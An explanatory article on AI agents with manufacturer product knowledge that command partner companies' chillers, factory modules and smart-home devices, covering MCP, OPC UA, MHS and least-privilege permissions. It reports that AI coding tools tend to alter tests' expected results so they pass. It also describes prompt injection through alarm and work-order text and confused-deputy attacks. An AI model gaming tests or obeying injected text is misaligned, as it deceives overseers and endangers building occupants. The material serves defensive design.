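# AI agents with manufacturer-specific knowledge that command other companies' hardware and software: permissions, authentication and the spread of a compromise

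## What are vendor-specific knowledge agents?

A vendor-specific knowledge agent is AI software that has detailed knowledge of one manufacturer's products and can act on it through connections to equipment and software, some of which other companies run. The knowledge covers manuals, fault codes, command sets and safe operating limits. The phrase is a description, not an established industry term. Manufacturers sell such products as copilots, virtual engineers or engineering agents, but a product with one of those names may not fit the description.

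An agent here is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, often without a person approving each step. A tool is a function that other software offers to the model, such as "read the alarms" or "change the schedule". For example, software that looks up a fault code, checks the machine's sensors and then changes a setting is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains the code is not.

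### An invented example: one agent, 200 buildings

In this invented example, a chiller manufacturer runs an agent in the cloud for 40 customers with 5 buildings each, 200 buildings in all. A chiller cools water, which pumps circulate through a building to cool the air. The agent reaches the chillers through a building-management platform, run by another firm, that owners use to supervise their heating and cooling.

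The agent can perform six operations. It can read telemetry (the machine's stream of measurements), read alarms, change the water temperature set-point (the temperature the chiller is set to maintain), change schedules, update firmware (the software stored in the machine) and open work orders for technicians. All but the first two change something, though to very different degrees. A work order sends a technician to look, while a firmware update replaces the software that runs the machine.

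Four parties have a stake in each command. The chiller manufacturer is the agent maker, and the firm behind the building-management platform is the platform operator. The building owner bears the consequences if the cooling fails. The AI model supplier, often a separate company, provides the language model that picks the agent's actions. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes an AI agent for buildings called ARIA that sends its queries to several language models through an Amazon service called Bedrock. AWS says these models include Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, and describes splitting one question between the two.

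In the example, the building-management platform is a partner system, meaning hardware or software that accepts the agent's commands but is run by a company other than the agent's maker. A connector is software that turns the agent's requests into commands the platform understands. RCR Wireless reported on one such connector, a driver that links the AI of the Canadian firm BrainBox AI to the Niagara Framework, a building-automation platform with more than 920,000 installations by the company's count.

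Before accepting a request, the platform checks a credential, which is digital proof of who is asking or what the holder may do. A common kind is the access token, which lets its holder use a service within stated limits, usually for a limited time. A credential's scope is the set of operations and resources it permits, such as "read alarms in these five buildings".

A trust boundary is a point where data or commands need checking because they pass between parties that do not fully trust each other. The example has trust boundaries between the manufacturer and the platform operator, between the platform and each owner's building, and between the manufacturer and its model supplier. The blast radius is everything an attacker can reach or change after compromising one component. If a single credential opened every building, its theft would expose all 200, but a separate credential for each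 customer would limit the exposure to 5.

Chillers and their controllers are also operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical processes. A wrong command to OT may warm a server room before anyone notices, while a wrong entry in an office database can usually be corrected.

### Three arrangements

Products that fit the description, or come near it, differ in who builds the agent and whose systems it enters.

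The chiller example shows the first arrangement, in which a manufacturer's own agent commands partner systems. The closest real counterpart is ARIA, an agent from BrainBox AI, which the American heating and cooling equipment maker Trane Technologies bought in January 2025. According to BrainBox AI's *ARIA* page, facilities teams can give the agent simple tasks such as adjusting schedules and set-points, two of the six operations in the example. BrainBox AI (2025) also said that its cloud building-management system, which works with ARIA, integrates with all major brands of building automation and already ran in more than 2,000 buildings. That figure covers the cloud system and doesn't show how many owners let ARIA change anything.

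Trane claims less for the agent than BrainBox AI does. When Trane Technologies (2025) launched ARIA under its own name, it promised "insights and recommendations" and left automatic adjustments to a separate product, AI Control, which it had built into its own controllers. Trane's page for ARIA adds that customers may need custom integration to get similar results. ARIA is on sale, but the claim that it changes settings comes from BrainBox AI's marketing. A newer product is closer to the example's subject. In September 2026, Trane Technologies' *Trane® Introduces New AI and Digital Solutions* presented AI Control for Water Systems, which "helps adjust chiller plant setpoints", although Trane does not describe it as an agent that picks its own tools.

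Siemens, the German industrial group, has stated the cross-company ambition most openly but has so far shipped something narrower. In May 2025 it announced industrial agents that could carry out whole processes without human intervention, and said it had designed them to integrate with third-party agents (Siemens, 2025). Its Eigen Engineering Agent went on sale in April 2026 for factory automation projects, and in November Siemens extended it to SIMATIC PCS 7, a control system for chemical, pharmaceutical and oil and gas plants. Eigen has deep product knowledge, but in PCS 7 it works on Siemens' own engineering software, separately from the running plant, and engineers approve the results before anything moves to production.

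Honeywell is at an earlier stage with Forge Cognition, whose agents verify building alarms and coordinate responses across connected systems. According to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026), Honeywell was piloting it in October at six named sites, including a hotel in Dubai and a shopping mall in Singapore. Customers can run it in manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode.

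In the second arrangement, a platform hosts agents from several makers, and the platform operator decides which ones to admit. In May 2025, Siemens announced a plan for such a hub on its online marketplace, Siemens Xcelerator, where customers could obtain agents from Siemens and from third parties. Only one outside product has demonstrably reached customers. Arora (2025), in *Siemens and rhobot.ai Expand Collaboration with Edge-Native AI Solution*, reported that AI from the company rhobot.ai had gone on sale through the marketplace that October. It runs on Siemens' industrial computers, and Siemens says that it tunes machine settings, refines control logic and communicates directly with the machines. It is less clear whether the product counts as an agent, since Arora describes rhobot.ai's field as probabilistic AI, which need not involve a language model. There is a clearer example in business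 software, though it doesn't involve machinery. Google Cloud lists agents from the file-storage company Box and the business-data company Dun & Bradstreet among those that partners have announced for its Gemini Enterprise platform.

In the third arrangement, the customer brings a general-purpose agent and the manufacturer supplies the knowledge and tools. CODESYS, which makes software for programming industrial controllers, released such a product on 28 April 2026. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that lets agents find and call tools offered by other software. According to CODESYS's *AI Meets IEC 61131-3*, the customer chooses the model, and CODESYS provides background knowledge files to load into it and tools for reading and changing control programs. The model can look up any function in the customer's own software libraries, including the function's parameters.

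These tools edit a project in the development software. Tools for monitoring and debugging running controllers are planned but have not shipped.

Accounts of how independently the CODESYS product works conflict. According to ABI Research's *CODESYS Catches Up to Leading PLC Engineering Suppliers*, MCP runs 20 of the company's services autonomously. CODESYS itself writes that a fully agentic mode, with no human confirmation at each step, is not yet possible. The company's account should count for more, though its paper is not quite consistent, because it also describes a cycle of writing, checking and correcting code that runs automatically while the engineer watches. Among other suppliers, ABI Research names ABB, Siemens and SUPCON as supporters of MCP, and Beckhoff's *Open, model-independent AI assistance for automation programming and controls engineering* describes an assistant to which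 customers can attach their own MCP tools.

In Automation World's *Why Bring-Your-Own-Agent Changes Industrial Automation*, Fredrik Ryden, chief executive of Olis Robotics, argues that customers should bring their own agents. An agent built into a vendor's product, he says, can't see the customer's maintenance logs, production targets or business systems. Ryden's company sells software that feeds data to customers' own agents, but the argument holds regardless. Customers who bring their own agent also take on responsibility for it. CODESYS says that selecting and configuring the model is up to the user, which makes the customer the agent maker, with the duties of one.

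It is unclear how many plants and buildings will give these agents real control. Weaver (2026) judged in *Agentic Industrial AI Will Be All over Hannover Messe*, written before the April 2026 trade fair, that suppliers were moving faster than many customers were ready for, and that traditionally cautious buyers would be uneasy about entrusting production to a black box.

### How an agent differs from an ordinary integration

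Companies connected their equipment to one another's software long before language models, and some of those connections already act without a human in the loop. For example, Siemens' *Comfort AI* (2026) calculates the best indoor temperature every 15 minutes and sends it to the building as a command. Siemens offers gateways that link it to different makers' devices. The calculation may be complex, but the output is always a temperature sent at a fixed interval, so an engineer can specify in advance what kind of command the software will send and set limits on it.

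An agent chooses its commands at run time instead of following a sequence written in advance. In an example from CODESYS, an engineer asks for a controller that switches on at one threshold and off at another. The model inspects the project, looks up the available libraries, writes the code, attaches it to the main program and runs the error checks. If the checks find errors, it revises the code and tries again. A slightly different request or project would produce a different sequence.

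This freedom makes the product useful, but it also allows errors that a fixed program would not make. In internal trials, CODESYS found that models sometimes guessed how a library function worked instead of looking it up, and produced code that compiled but did not behave as the library's author intended. The company also warns that AI tools tend to change a test's expected result to make the test pass, which leaves the bug in place, and that some operations, including deletion, take effect immediately. In the chiller example, the manufacturer can test each of the six operations thoroughly before launch, but not every order and combination in which the agent might use them across 200 buildings.

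An agent also reads text that outsiders can write. When an ordinary integration receives an alarm message, it stores or displays the text, and the wording doesn't affect what the program does next. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in that material so that the model treats it as an instruction. The chiller agent might encounter such text in an alarm description or in a note that a contractor typed into a work order.

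Existing products take in this kind of material. AWS says that ARIA learns from equipment manuals and energy bills, and the bills presumably come from a utility that neither the agent maker nor the building owner controls. Honeywell's agents classify building alarms, which have labels typed by people. These examples show that the channel exists, but they are not evidence that anyone has attacked either product.

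The danger comes from software that both reads text from outside and chooses its actions freely. Hostile wording in an alarm has little effect on a program with a fixed list of responses, and an outsider would have nowhere to write an instruction if a freely choosing agent read only numbers from its own sensors.

### Why product knowledge raises the stakes

If an attacker took control of a general-purpose agent with access to a chiller, the agent would see a list of values with terse names and have to guess which ones mattered. CODESYS describes the same problem in programming, where a model without knowledge of the project fills the gaps with statistical guesses. Many wrong guesses would fail, so the agent's lack of knowledge provides some unintended protection.

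The manufacturer's agent does not have this limitation. Its knowledge includes service functions, which manufacturers provide so that technicians can test, calibrate or restart a machine, and which building staff may never use. It also includes how far each value can safely go and which protection responds when a value exceeds that limit.

Siemens' agent for process plants lets an engineer ask how a temperature signal reaches the logic that shuts the plant down. According to Siemens, tracing a single interlock (a rule that blocks or stops equipment under unsafe conditions) by hand can take hours when the documentation is incomplete. The agent would save an intruder the same hours. Siemens' design keeps the agent separate from the running plant, so its answers alone can't operate any equipment. The hypothetical chiller agent, by contrast, has both the service knowledge and the power to change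 set-points, schedules and firmware.

An attacker who misdirects a manufacturer's agent gains the use of both its expertise and its access, at every site the agent serves. Secrecy about the product was never much of a defence, because manuals circulate and a determined attacker could study them. But studying a manual takes time and skill, and it doesn't provide credentials.

Product knowledge also helps prevent accidents, because an agent with access to the chiller's limits is less likely to request a temperature outside them by mistake. For honest errors, this benefit may well outweigh the added risk. It helps less against deception, because the attacker is trying to mislead the same model that consults the limits. Limits built into the chiller's own controller protect better, as long as the agent cannot rewrite them. The agent in the example might be able to, since it can update the firmware.

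## How does a command reach another company's equipment?

The AI model writes a request as text, the agent's software converts the text into a structured message, and a connector converts the message into a command that the other company's system accepts. Most of the checks along the way cover the form of the command, such as whether a temperature setting is a number, and few cover whether the change is a good idea.

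### One set-point change, step by step

In the invented chiller example, suppose the night is mild and the agent decides to raise one building's water temperature set-point from 7 °C to 8 °C. The table traces that change for the case where the manufacturer runs both the connector and the MCP server (the program that offers tools to the agent).

| Step | Who runs it | What it checks | What it takes on trust |
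|---|---|---|---|
| Stored product knowledge | Chiller manufacturer | Nothing at run time; staff review the documents beforehand | The manual matches this chiller and its firmware |
| Model's proposal | Model supplier, under the manufacturer's instructions | Nothing reliably, though the model may compare 8 °C with the manual | Telemetry, alarm text and tool descriptions |
| Tool call | Manufacturer's agent software | Whether a person must confirm, if the manufacturer has set such a rule | The model chose the right tool and building |
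| MCP server | Manufacturer | The form of the request, the agent's access and the number of calls | The change serves a legitimate purpose |
| Connector | Manufacturer | Whether the building and chiller appear in its address list | The list points to the right machine |
| Platform's interface | Platform operator | The credential, its scope and perhaps a permitted range | Nobody has misled the agent |
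| Chiller controller | Building owner, on the manufacturer's hardware | Built-in temperature limits | Any command from the platform is genuine |

The command passes between companies three times: when the model's output returns to the manufacturer, when the connector contacts the platform, and when the platform contacts the building. The first handoff is easy to overlook. After it, the manufacturer's software sends the output on with the manufacturer's credential, and the platform receives what looks like an ordinary request from a known partner.

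The model never contacts the chiller directly. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which software combines the task and the equipment's current state into text, the model replies in text, and another program converts the reply into a structured form that machines can process. In Xia's design, a digital twin (a digital representation that stays synchronised with the physical equipment) supplies the current state and offers functions for changing it. Xia lists the dependence on precise digital representations as a limitation. If the record of the chiller is out of date, the agent can send a correctly formatted command that is wrong for the machine.

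### How the agent finds and calls a tool

In MCP, a client in the agent's software calls tools offered by a server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client can request a list of tools from the server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which specifies in machine-readable form the values the tool accepts. The schema for the chiller's set-point tool might require a building, a chiller and a temperature. The model reads the descriptions and picks a tool, the client sends a call with the tool's name and the chosen values, and the server returns a result or an error.

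The list can differ between agents because a server may show only the tools that each agent's credential permits. An agent with read-only access, for example, would not see the firmware tool. Clients can keep a copy of the list for a period that the server suggests, five minutes in the specification's example. A tool may therefore stay on an agent's list after the server has withdrawn it, so the server also has to check access at each call.

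The specification puts firmer duties on servers than on clients. Servers must validate every input, control access, limit how often clients call tools and sanitize what the tools return. The specification only recommends that clients ask a person to confirm sensitive operations, show that person the values and keep a log, and that a person always be able to refuse a call. A manufacturer could therefore let its agent change set-points in 200 buildings overnight with nobody watching and still conform to the protocol. A server can pause a call and request confirmation itself, but the answer comes through the client, so the server can't necessarily verify that a person gave it.

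Validation has limits too. A schema can require a number within a set range, but it would accept 8 °C for both an empty office and a building with a server room that needs colder water. When a value is out of range, the server returns an error describing the problem, and the specification recommends passing the error to the model so that it can correct the value and try again. But a misdirected agent could use these errors to find the most extreme value that the server accepts.

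Servers can also label their tools, for example as read-only or destructive, and clients can use the labels to decide when to ask for confirmation. By default, clients should assume that an unlabeled tool may change or destroy something. But a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so clients must treat labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. In the chiller example, the manufacturer runs both client and server, so the labels are as reliable as its own engineering. If the agent used the platform operator's server instead, the manufacturer would depend on the operator to label the tools correctly.

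The current version of MCP dates from July 2026, and the next is targeted for 30 March 2027 (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*). The July version dropped sessions, so each request now carries its own protocol version and client details (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *The 2026-07-28 Specification*). Each request also carries the tool's name in a header, outside the message body. A gateway in front of the server could therefore refuse every firmware update by reading only the header.

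Limiting the size of a set-point change is harder for such a checkpoint. A server can also have clients copy chosen values into headers, but the specification excludes decimal numbers there, so a temperature of 7.5 °C would have to be sent as text or as 75 tenths of a degree.

Without sessions, the model also has to carry identifiers from one call to the next. A server might return an identifier for a schedule change in progress, which the model would include in later calls. Under the specification, an identifier grants no rights by itself, and servers that authenticate callers should check on every call that the caller is authorized to use it. Without this check, a model that sends the wrong identifier could make a sensible change to another customer's building.

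### From a tool call to a machine

MCP covers the path only as far as the MCP server. Beyond that, much industrial equipment uses OPC UA, a vendor-neutral protocol maintained by an industry association called the OPC Foundation. An OPC UA server presents a machine as a hierarchy of objects. These contain variables, such as a measured temperature, and methods, which are functions that other programs can call. Each item has a declared type, so a method that expects a number will not accept a sentence.

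In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026), Köhle, Anicic and colleagues from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich joined the two protocols by giving each factory module its own MCP server, which presents the module's OPC UA methods as tools. Only that server holds the module's network address and the exact form of each method. The agent has just each tool's name, description and schema. In this design, the MCP server and the connector are one program.

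For the set-point change, such a server would receive the names of the building and the chiller, and the value 8 °C. It would look up the address of the platform's OPC UA server, call the set-point method there and return the reply to the model. An engineer who replaced the equipment would need to update only the MCP server. But the agent can't see where its command goes. If someone altered the stored address, the agent would keep calling the same tool while a different machine responded.

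The researchers tested their design on a simulated factory modelled on a small demonstration line. A hexagonal conveyor carries plates between six modules that dispense the plates, fit wooden blocks to them, inspect them, and recycle or deliver them. The researchers used Gemma 4, an open-weight language model with 31 billion parameters. They compared three arrangements: a central agent directing one agent per module (the orchestrator), module agents that message one another (peer-to-peer), and a single agent controlling everything. They ran each arrangement ten times on each of nine production tasks.

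| Task | Orchestrator | Peer-to-peer | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5: one order at a time, including refills and recycling | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6: two orders at once | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 7: one module holds only defective blocks | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| 8: a module reports success but places no blocks | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 9: the conveyor reports success but the plate stays put | 100% | 50% | 40% |
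| Average over the nine tasks | 87% | 93% | 93% |

Each task was run ten times, so a 10-point gap represents a single run. No arrangement was best on every task. In tasks 8 and 9, a machine reported success when nothing had happened. A fixed program would normally have accepted the report, but the agents often inferred from inspections or plate positions that it was false and found another way to finish the order. The same problem could arise with the chiller. If the platform reported that the set-point was now 8 °C, the agent would still need telemetry to check whether the water had warmed.

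The orchestrator completed task 7 only twice, using 258 and 292 tool calls, each of which could have moved something on real equipment. An agent that knew about the defect in advance could have done it with 18.

Köhle and colleagues also placed a filter outside the model. Before each decision, a separate program removed tools that made no physical sense at that moment, such as inspecting a plate that was not yet in the inspection module. A similar filter could hide the chiller's firmware tool while the machine is running. The filter would not stop a harmful set-point, because the chiller can usually carry it out.

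These results show that a model can operate simulated machines through MCP and OPC UA. They are not evidence about commands that pass between companies, because one team controlled every component and nobody tried to attack the system. The researchers also propose a more cautious use, in which agents write a production sequence, test it in simulation and give it to an engineer to approve.

### Machine descriptions for agents

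In the factory experiment, the researchers wrote instructions on each module's layout and workings. Doing this for every machine on the market would be slow, and the OPC Foundation wants AI systems to use existing descriptions. Its companion specifications define how a particular industry or type of device presents information through OPC UA, so products from different makers describe the same things in the same way.

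In April 2026, the OPC Foundation (2026) announced that it would convert all of these specifications, more than 430, into formats that AI systems can search. A prototype already covers the core OPC UA specification and has an MCP interface that lets agents query the documents but not operate machines.

The conversion would help fill gaps in the information available to a vendor-specific knowledge agent. A chiller manufacturer, for example, knows its own machines thoroughly but knows much less about other firms' pumps, meters and platforms. Better descriptions of that equipment would also save time for an intruder with a general-purpose agent.

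A companion specification describes a type of device rather than a particular installation, so it can't include the fact that a contractor connected two temperature sensors the wrong way round in one of the 200 buildings.

### Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard

In August 2026, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, introduced another way to connect agents to equipment, the Model Hardware Standard (MHS). It specifies a common kind of driver, the software that translates between a computer and a hardware device. Anthropic opened MHS as a research preview to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers. MHS works with any language model, including models from OpenAI, as Fortune (2026) noted.

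An MHS driver offers a small set of basic commands, or primitives. "Read" obtains a value, such as the current temperature, and "write" sets one. Every device with a driver understands these commands, and agents can discover the devices in a standard format, so nobody has to build a separate translator for each pair of agent and device. *Model Hardware Standard*, an analysis by the technology firm noze, cites OPC UA and SiLA 2, a 2018 standard for laboratory instruments, as earlier common interfaces for equipment. noze considers MHS new because a language model can read its device descriptions, which include physical constraints and safety limits.

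The description starts with tags, which state facts in ordinary language that the code may not reveal, such as the weight of a robot arm. The person who sets up the device writes these facts or supplies them in conversation with an agent that asks about the equipment. The driver then automatically turns the tags into a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives a robot arm's speed and angles as examples of such limits.

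Anthropic has not explained how a sentence in a tag becomes a limit that the driver enforces. If a user forgets a limit, or types 50 instead of 5, the driver may enforce the wrong value or none. The chiller manufacturer's engineers would probably supply better limits than a building owner answering an agent's questions.

Agents can control the hardware through MCP, the command line or code files. Anthropic describes MCP as only one of these routes, although Fortune describes the standard as built on MCP. The difference affects security because a confirmation prompt or call limit in an MCP server doesn't apply to commands the agent enters at the command line. All three routes use the driver, so a limit that must always hold belongs there or in the device itself. noze also argues that limits belong in the driver, since software isolation can't contain an error that moves a robot arm.

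Code files also let the work continue without the agent. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude adjusted a laser, watched the effect through a camera and repeated this until it could write a script that aligned the laser with a single command. QuEra Computing, which builds quantum computers, used agents to improve a script that restores a laser to its exact frequency. According to noze, the engineers' original script worked 58% of the time. After hundreds of automated revisions, the new script succeeded in 695 of 700 tests with no agent involved.

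An engineer can read and test such a script before use, which is not possible with choices an agent makes while running. However, one approval may cover every step in the script, and switching off the agent does not stop a script that is already running. A building owner who withdrew the chiller agent's access would also need to find any scripts it had left behind and the credentials they used.

noze sees the same pattern in every pilot, with the agent producing a script and then leaving. That goes too far. Anthropic also describes an agent at the University of Washington that watches a DNA-copying reaction as it happens and halts it at the right moment.

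Outsiders can't yet examine how the standard works. On 29 August 2026, noze found no public specification, licence, conformance tests or written security model, and none appears to have been published by early December. Anthropic says it will make MHS open source after the preview and publish guidance on deploying it safely. So far, the evidence that drivers enforce their limits is Anthropic's own description and a few pilots, including a small safety test at Carnegie Mellon University.

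### Seven programs behind one interface

MHS grew out of work at Janelia Research Campus, an American biomedical research centre, where the scientist Virginie Ruetten used a microscope rig that needed seven programs from different vendors. According to noze, the programs had to start in a fixed order, and the detectors and cameras ran in separate software. MHS replaced the seven programs with one record of the rig's current state in the computer's shared memory, which any program can attach to and read. Adding a camera now takes minutes instead of days.

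Under the old arrangement, each vendor's program had its own interface, so a fault or an intruder in the camera software had no ready-made path to the detectors' data. Probably no one intended this separation as protection. With the shared record, a program that connects to monitor one instrument can read the state of them all. noze mentions only reading, and it is unclear which programs can also change the record or send commands through it.

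This was probably a good tradeoff for Janelia. The programs came from different vendors but all ran on one laboratory's equipment, so the boundaries between them rarely separated parties with reason to distrust each other.

noze reports that the Carnegie Mellon team connected a plate reader whose only interface was a screen for a human operator, although Anthropic says that MHS does not yet work with hardware that lacks a programming interface. If a driver operates the screen, the vendor's software presumably can't distinguish the driver from a person, and a warning meant for the operator may reach nobody.

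Replacing several programs with one driver would be riskier in the chiller example, because the connector and the platform's interface belong to different companies. A driver that let the agent write directly to the chiller's controller would bypass the platform's credential check and any range limit or log that the platform operator maintained. The manufacturer could build equivalent checks into the driver, but would then be checking its own agent.

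## What permissions does such an agent need?

The chiller agent needs only read access for most of its work. The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the access its current task requires. A permission can be limited by operation, building and time. In the invented example, six operations in 200 buildings make 1,200 combinations, and the agent needs two of them to diagnose a fault in one building.

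The table lists proposed permissions for the example. Standing access is access the agent always has. The frequencies are assumptions, given per building.

| Operation | Task that needs it | How often | Can anyone undo it? | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read telemetry | Diagnosis and energy tuning | Every few minutes | Nothing changes, but nobody can recall copied data | Standing |
| Read alarms | Diagnosis | A few times a week | As for telemetry | Standing |
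| Change set-point | Saving energy as the weather changes | Four times a day | The number, yes; the effects of warm water, not always | Standing within a narrow range |
| Change schedules | Holidays and new opening hours | Once a month | Yes, if someone kept the old schedule | Granted per task |
| Update firmware | Fixing faults and security flaws | Twice a year | Sometimes not | Withheld, with rare exceptions |
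| Open work orders | Sending a technician | Twice a month | Yes, until the technician sets out | Standing, with a daily cap |

### The six operations

Suppose a chiller's alarm goes off because too little water is flowing through it. The agent reads the alarm and the past month's measurements, and finds that the pressure drop across a strainer has been rising for three weeks. The manual lists a clogged strainer as the usual cause, so the agent opens a work order without changing anything on the chiller. A few faults show up only when someone changes a setting and watches the response. For those, the owner could let the agent adjust one chiller for half an hour, or leave the test to a technician.

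Read access also carries risks. Telemetry can reveal when a building is empty, and outsiders can plant instructions in alarm text, among other places. Even standing read access should therefore be separate for each customer.

Set-point changes are too frequent for a person to approve individually. Four changes a day in each of 200 buildings would require 800 approvals, which would take more than 13 hours at one minute each. A standing permission to change the set point within a range is more practical, perhaps 6 °C to 9 °C for an office and a narrower range for a building with a server room. A person would have to approve anything outside the range.

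A bad schedule does its damage when it takes effect, which can be days after the agent changes it. If the agent cancels Monday's cooling on a Friday evening, nobody may notice all weekend. Revoking the agent's credential on Saturday doesn't restore Monday's cooling, because the change stays in the schedule. It makes sense to grant permission to change schedules for one task at a time, to keep a copy of the old schedule and to give each temporary schedule an end date.

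Firmware updates require the most powerful access but happen least often. With two one-hour updates a year, a standing permission would go unused more than 99.9% of the time, but an intruder could use it during those idle hours to replace the software that enforces the chiller's temperature limits. A failed update can also leave a controller inoperable until a technician arrives, and some controllers cannot be returned to an older version.

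The agent can do most of its useful work without this permission. It can identify which chillers need an update and open a work order, and the manufacturer's staff can install the update through a separate program. For 200 buildings, staff would install 400 updates a year, or about one a day, which is manageable. This delays updates, which matters when an update closes a security hole. If the manufacturer can't accept the delay, it could give the agent permission to install one named firmware version on one chiller, valid for one hour.

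Narrow permissions also protect against requests that mix legitimate and illegitimate work. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance issued in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write to any file. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch on all devices and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. Permission to install only that patch would not have let it change the logs.

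A work order doesn't change the machine directly, but a technician may act on it. A misdirected agent could write an order telling a technician to raise a temperature limit by hand, and the platform couldn't check that change. A daily cap on work orders doesn't prevent this. It would help more to label orders written by software and require technicians to confirm unusual instructions with the owner.

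### Why agents receive more than this

Many platforms don't offer permissions this fine. Home Assistant, home-automation software that owners run themselves, groups the tools it offers to agents into sets, according to its *Model Context Protocol* page. One set, Device control, gives an agent access only to the devices that the owner has exposed to voice assistants. Another lets an agent read all logs and history and perform any action.

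The main address requires an administrator's account. By default, an agent that connects through it gets every set of tools, including sets that add-ons introduce later, so its permissions can grow without anyone deciding to expand them. The main address has a read-only option, which is off by default. Each set of tools also has its own address, where the option doesn't apply, so an agent given one of those addresses can still make changes even if the owner has switched on read-only.

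These defaults are easier to defend in a home than in a business. In a home, the person who connects the agent is usually affected by what it does, and can choose narrower sets of permissions. A chiller manufacturer would be choosing for 40 customers. Neither of the two sets would also suit a diagnostic agent, which needs to read everything about a chiller but write only work orders.

Agents also receive extra permissions because nobody knows their tasks in advance. The chiller agent chooses its commands as it works, so whoever sets its permissions is tempted to allow everything it might need. Over a year, every building will probably need all six operations. If the owners granted all 1,200 combinations on the first day, the agent would use about half of them on an ordinary day, to take readings and change set points. The unused half would include permission to update the firmware in every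 building.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two simpler examples of excessive permissions: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. In both cases the operation is reasonable, but it covers too many people. The chiller agent would have the same problem if its credential only allowed it to read alarms, but did so in all 200 buildings when the agent was diagnosing one.

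Owners often have no occasion to reconsider access once they have granted it. In the guidance's main scenario, which builds on this problem, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the purchasing agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert.

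The guidance calls this a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The logs are little help because they record every action under a trusted agent's name.

In the chiller example, the minor tool might be a weather service that the agent consults before changing a set-point. If the agent could only read telemetry and open work orders, an attacker who controlled the forecasts could learn about the buildings and waste technicians' time. If the agent could perform all six operations, the same attacker could try to trigger a firmware update. The weather service is equally insecure in both cases, so the difference in damage comes entirely from the agent's permissions.

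Software can rely on old approvals too. In another scenario from the guidance, an agent that sorts customer-support tickets uses another company's scheduling component, which received broad access at start-up without a thorough review. After an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions instead of checking each request. The attacker reaches account-management functions and then the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

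Checking every request would stop the platform from relying on stored decisions, but the permissions it checks against may be out of date if nobody has reviewed them. If a customer sold one of its five buildings and the list of permissions wasn't updated, the platform would still let the agent control the new owner's chiller. The platform operator needs to check permissions at each call, and the owners need permissions to expire on a set date unless someone renews them.

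The agencies invented these scenarios, and Home Assistant is one product, so the examples explain how excess permissions arise but not how common they are.

The agencies' advice is stricter than the table above. They recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Firmware updates clearly fall outside that limit, and set-point changes in a hospital probably do too. According to the same document, agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so some organisations have already gone further than the agencies advise.

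The agencies also suggest considering other ways to automate a repetitive task. This is a good suggestion for the chiller, because a fixed program could adjust the set-point for the weather, much as Siemens' Comfort AI does for indoor temperatures. The agent could then keep only its permissions for reading data and for work orders. It could no longer adjust the set-point for unusual circumstances, such as an event that fills the building on a Sunday, but a person could handle those.

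### Google Home's server for agents

On 16 September 2026, Google opened early access to Home MCP, a server through which outside agents can read and control the devices in a Google Home. Li (2026) reported in *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude control your smart home* that any agent that can call MCP tools can connect. Google names Hermes, OpenClaw, Anthropic's Claude and its own Antigravity. As in the chiller example, a platform operator has to decide what other companies' software may do with its customers' equipment.

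*Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an agent connected to Google Home has access to every device, from doorbells and thermostats to light bulbs, and to its event history. Early testers had agents summarise footage from several cameras. A parent can ask what the children did when they got home and receive the clips. An agent can also count the loads of laundry in a week, play spoken messages through a speaker, or build a dashboard that replaces Google's own app.

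The platform does not let agents unlock doors. Because the platform enforces this limit, it should hold even if someone has thoroughly deceived the agent. The limit also prevents consequences that nobody can reverse, since relocking a door doesn't remove a burglar who has already entered. A building-management platform could similarly refuse firmware updates from every agent, whatever the agent's maker had requested.

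Google was more cautious with its own assistant two years earlier. *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android* (Willison, 2024) quotes Google's notice that its Gemini chatbot could not perform some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors. The notice also told users not to rely on Gemini where a failure to start or stop something could cause injury. Willison inferred from the restrictions that Google had considered prompt injection "at least a bit". The earlier list concerned actions, while much of what Home MCP adds is read access, so the two lists aren't directly comparable.

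The broad read access is the weaker part of the design. A history of lights, doorbells and cameras shows when a family is usually out, and a burglar who has it doesn't need an agent to open the door. The chiller platform would have a similar weakness if it protected firmware carefully but let every agent read every building's occupancy pattern.

Before giving consent, the user must complete a long setup. They create a project in Google Cloud, turn on the Home API (the interface programs use to reach the home), and configure a consent screen under OAuth, a standard way to let one program use an account held with another. They then obtain an identifier and a secret for the agent, enter the address where Google should send them after consent, and publish the result as an app. Constantin notes that early access is limited to US subscribers to the most expensive Google Home plan, which costs $20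 a month.

Few people will complete such a difficult setup by accident, but completing it doesn't show that they understood what the agent would be able to do. Google even suggests asking the agent to do the configuration. The agent then helps set up its own access, and a user who clicks through its instructions may never consider whether that access is too broad. Google does warn in its documentation that connecting an agent "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour", depending on the agent.

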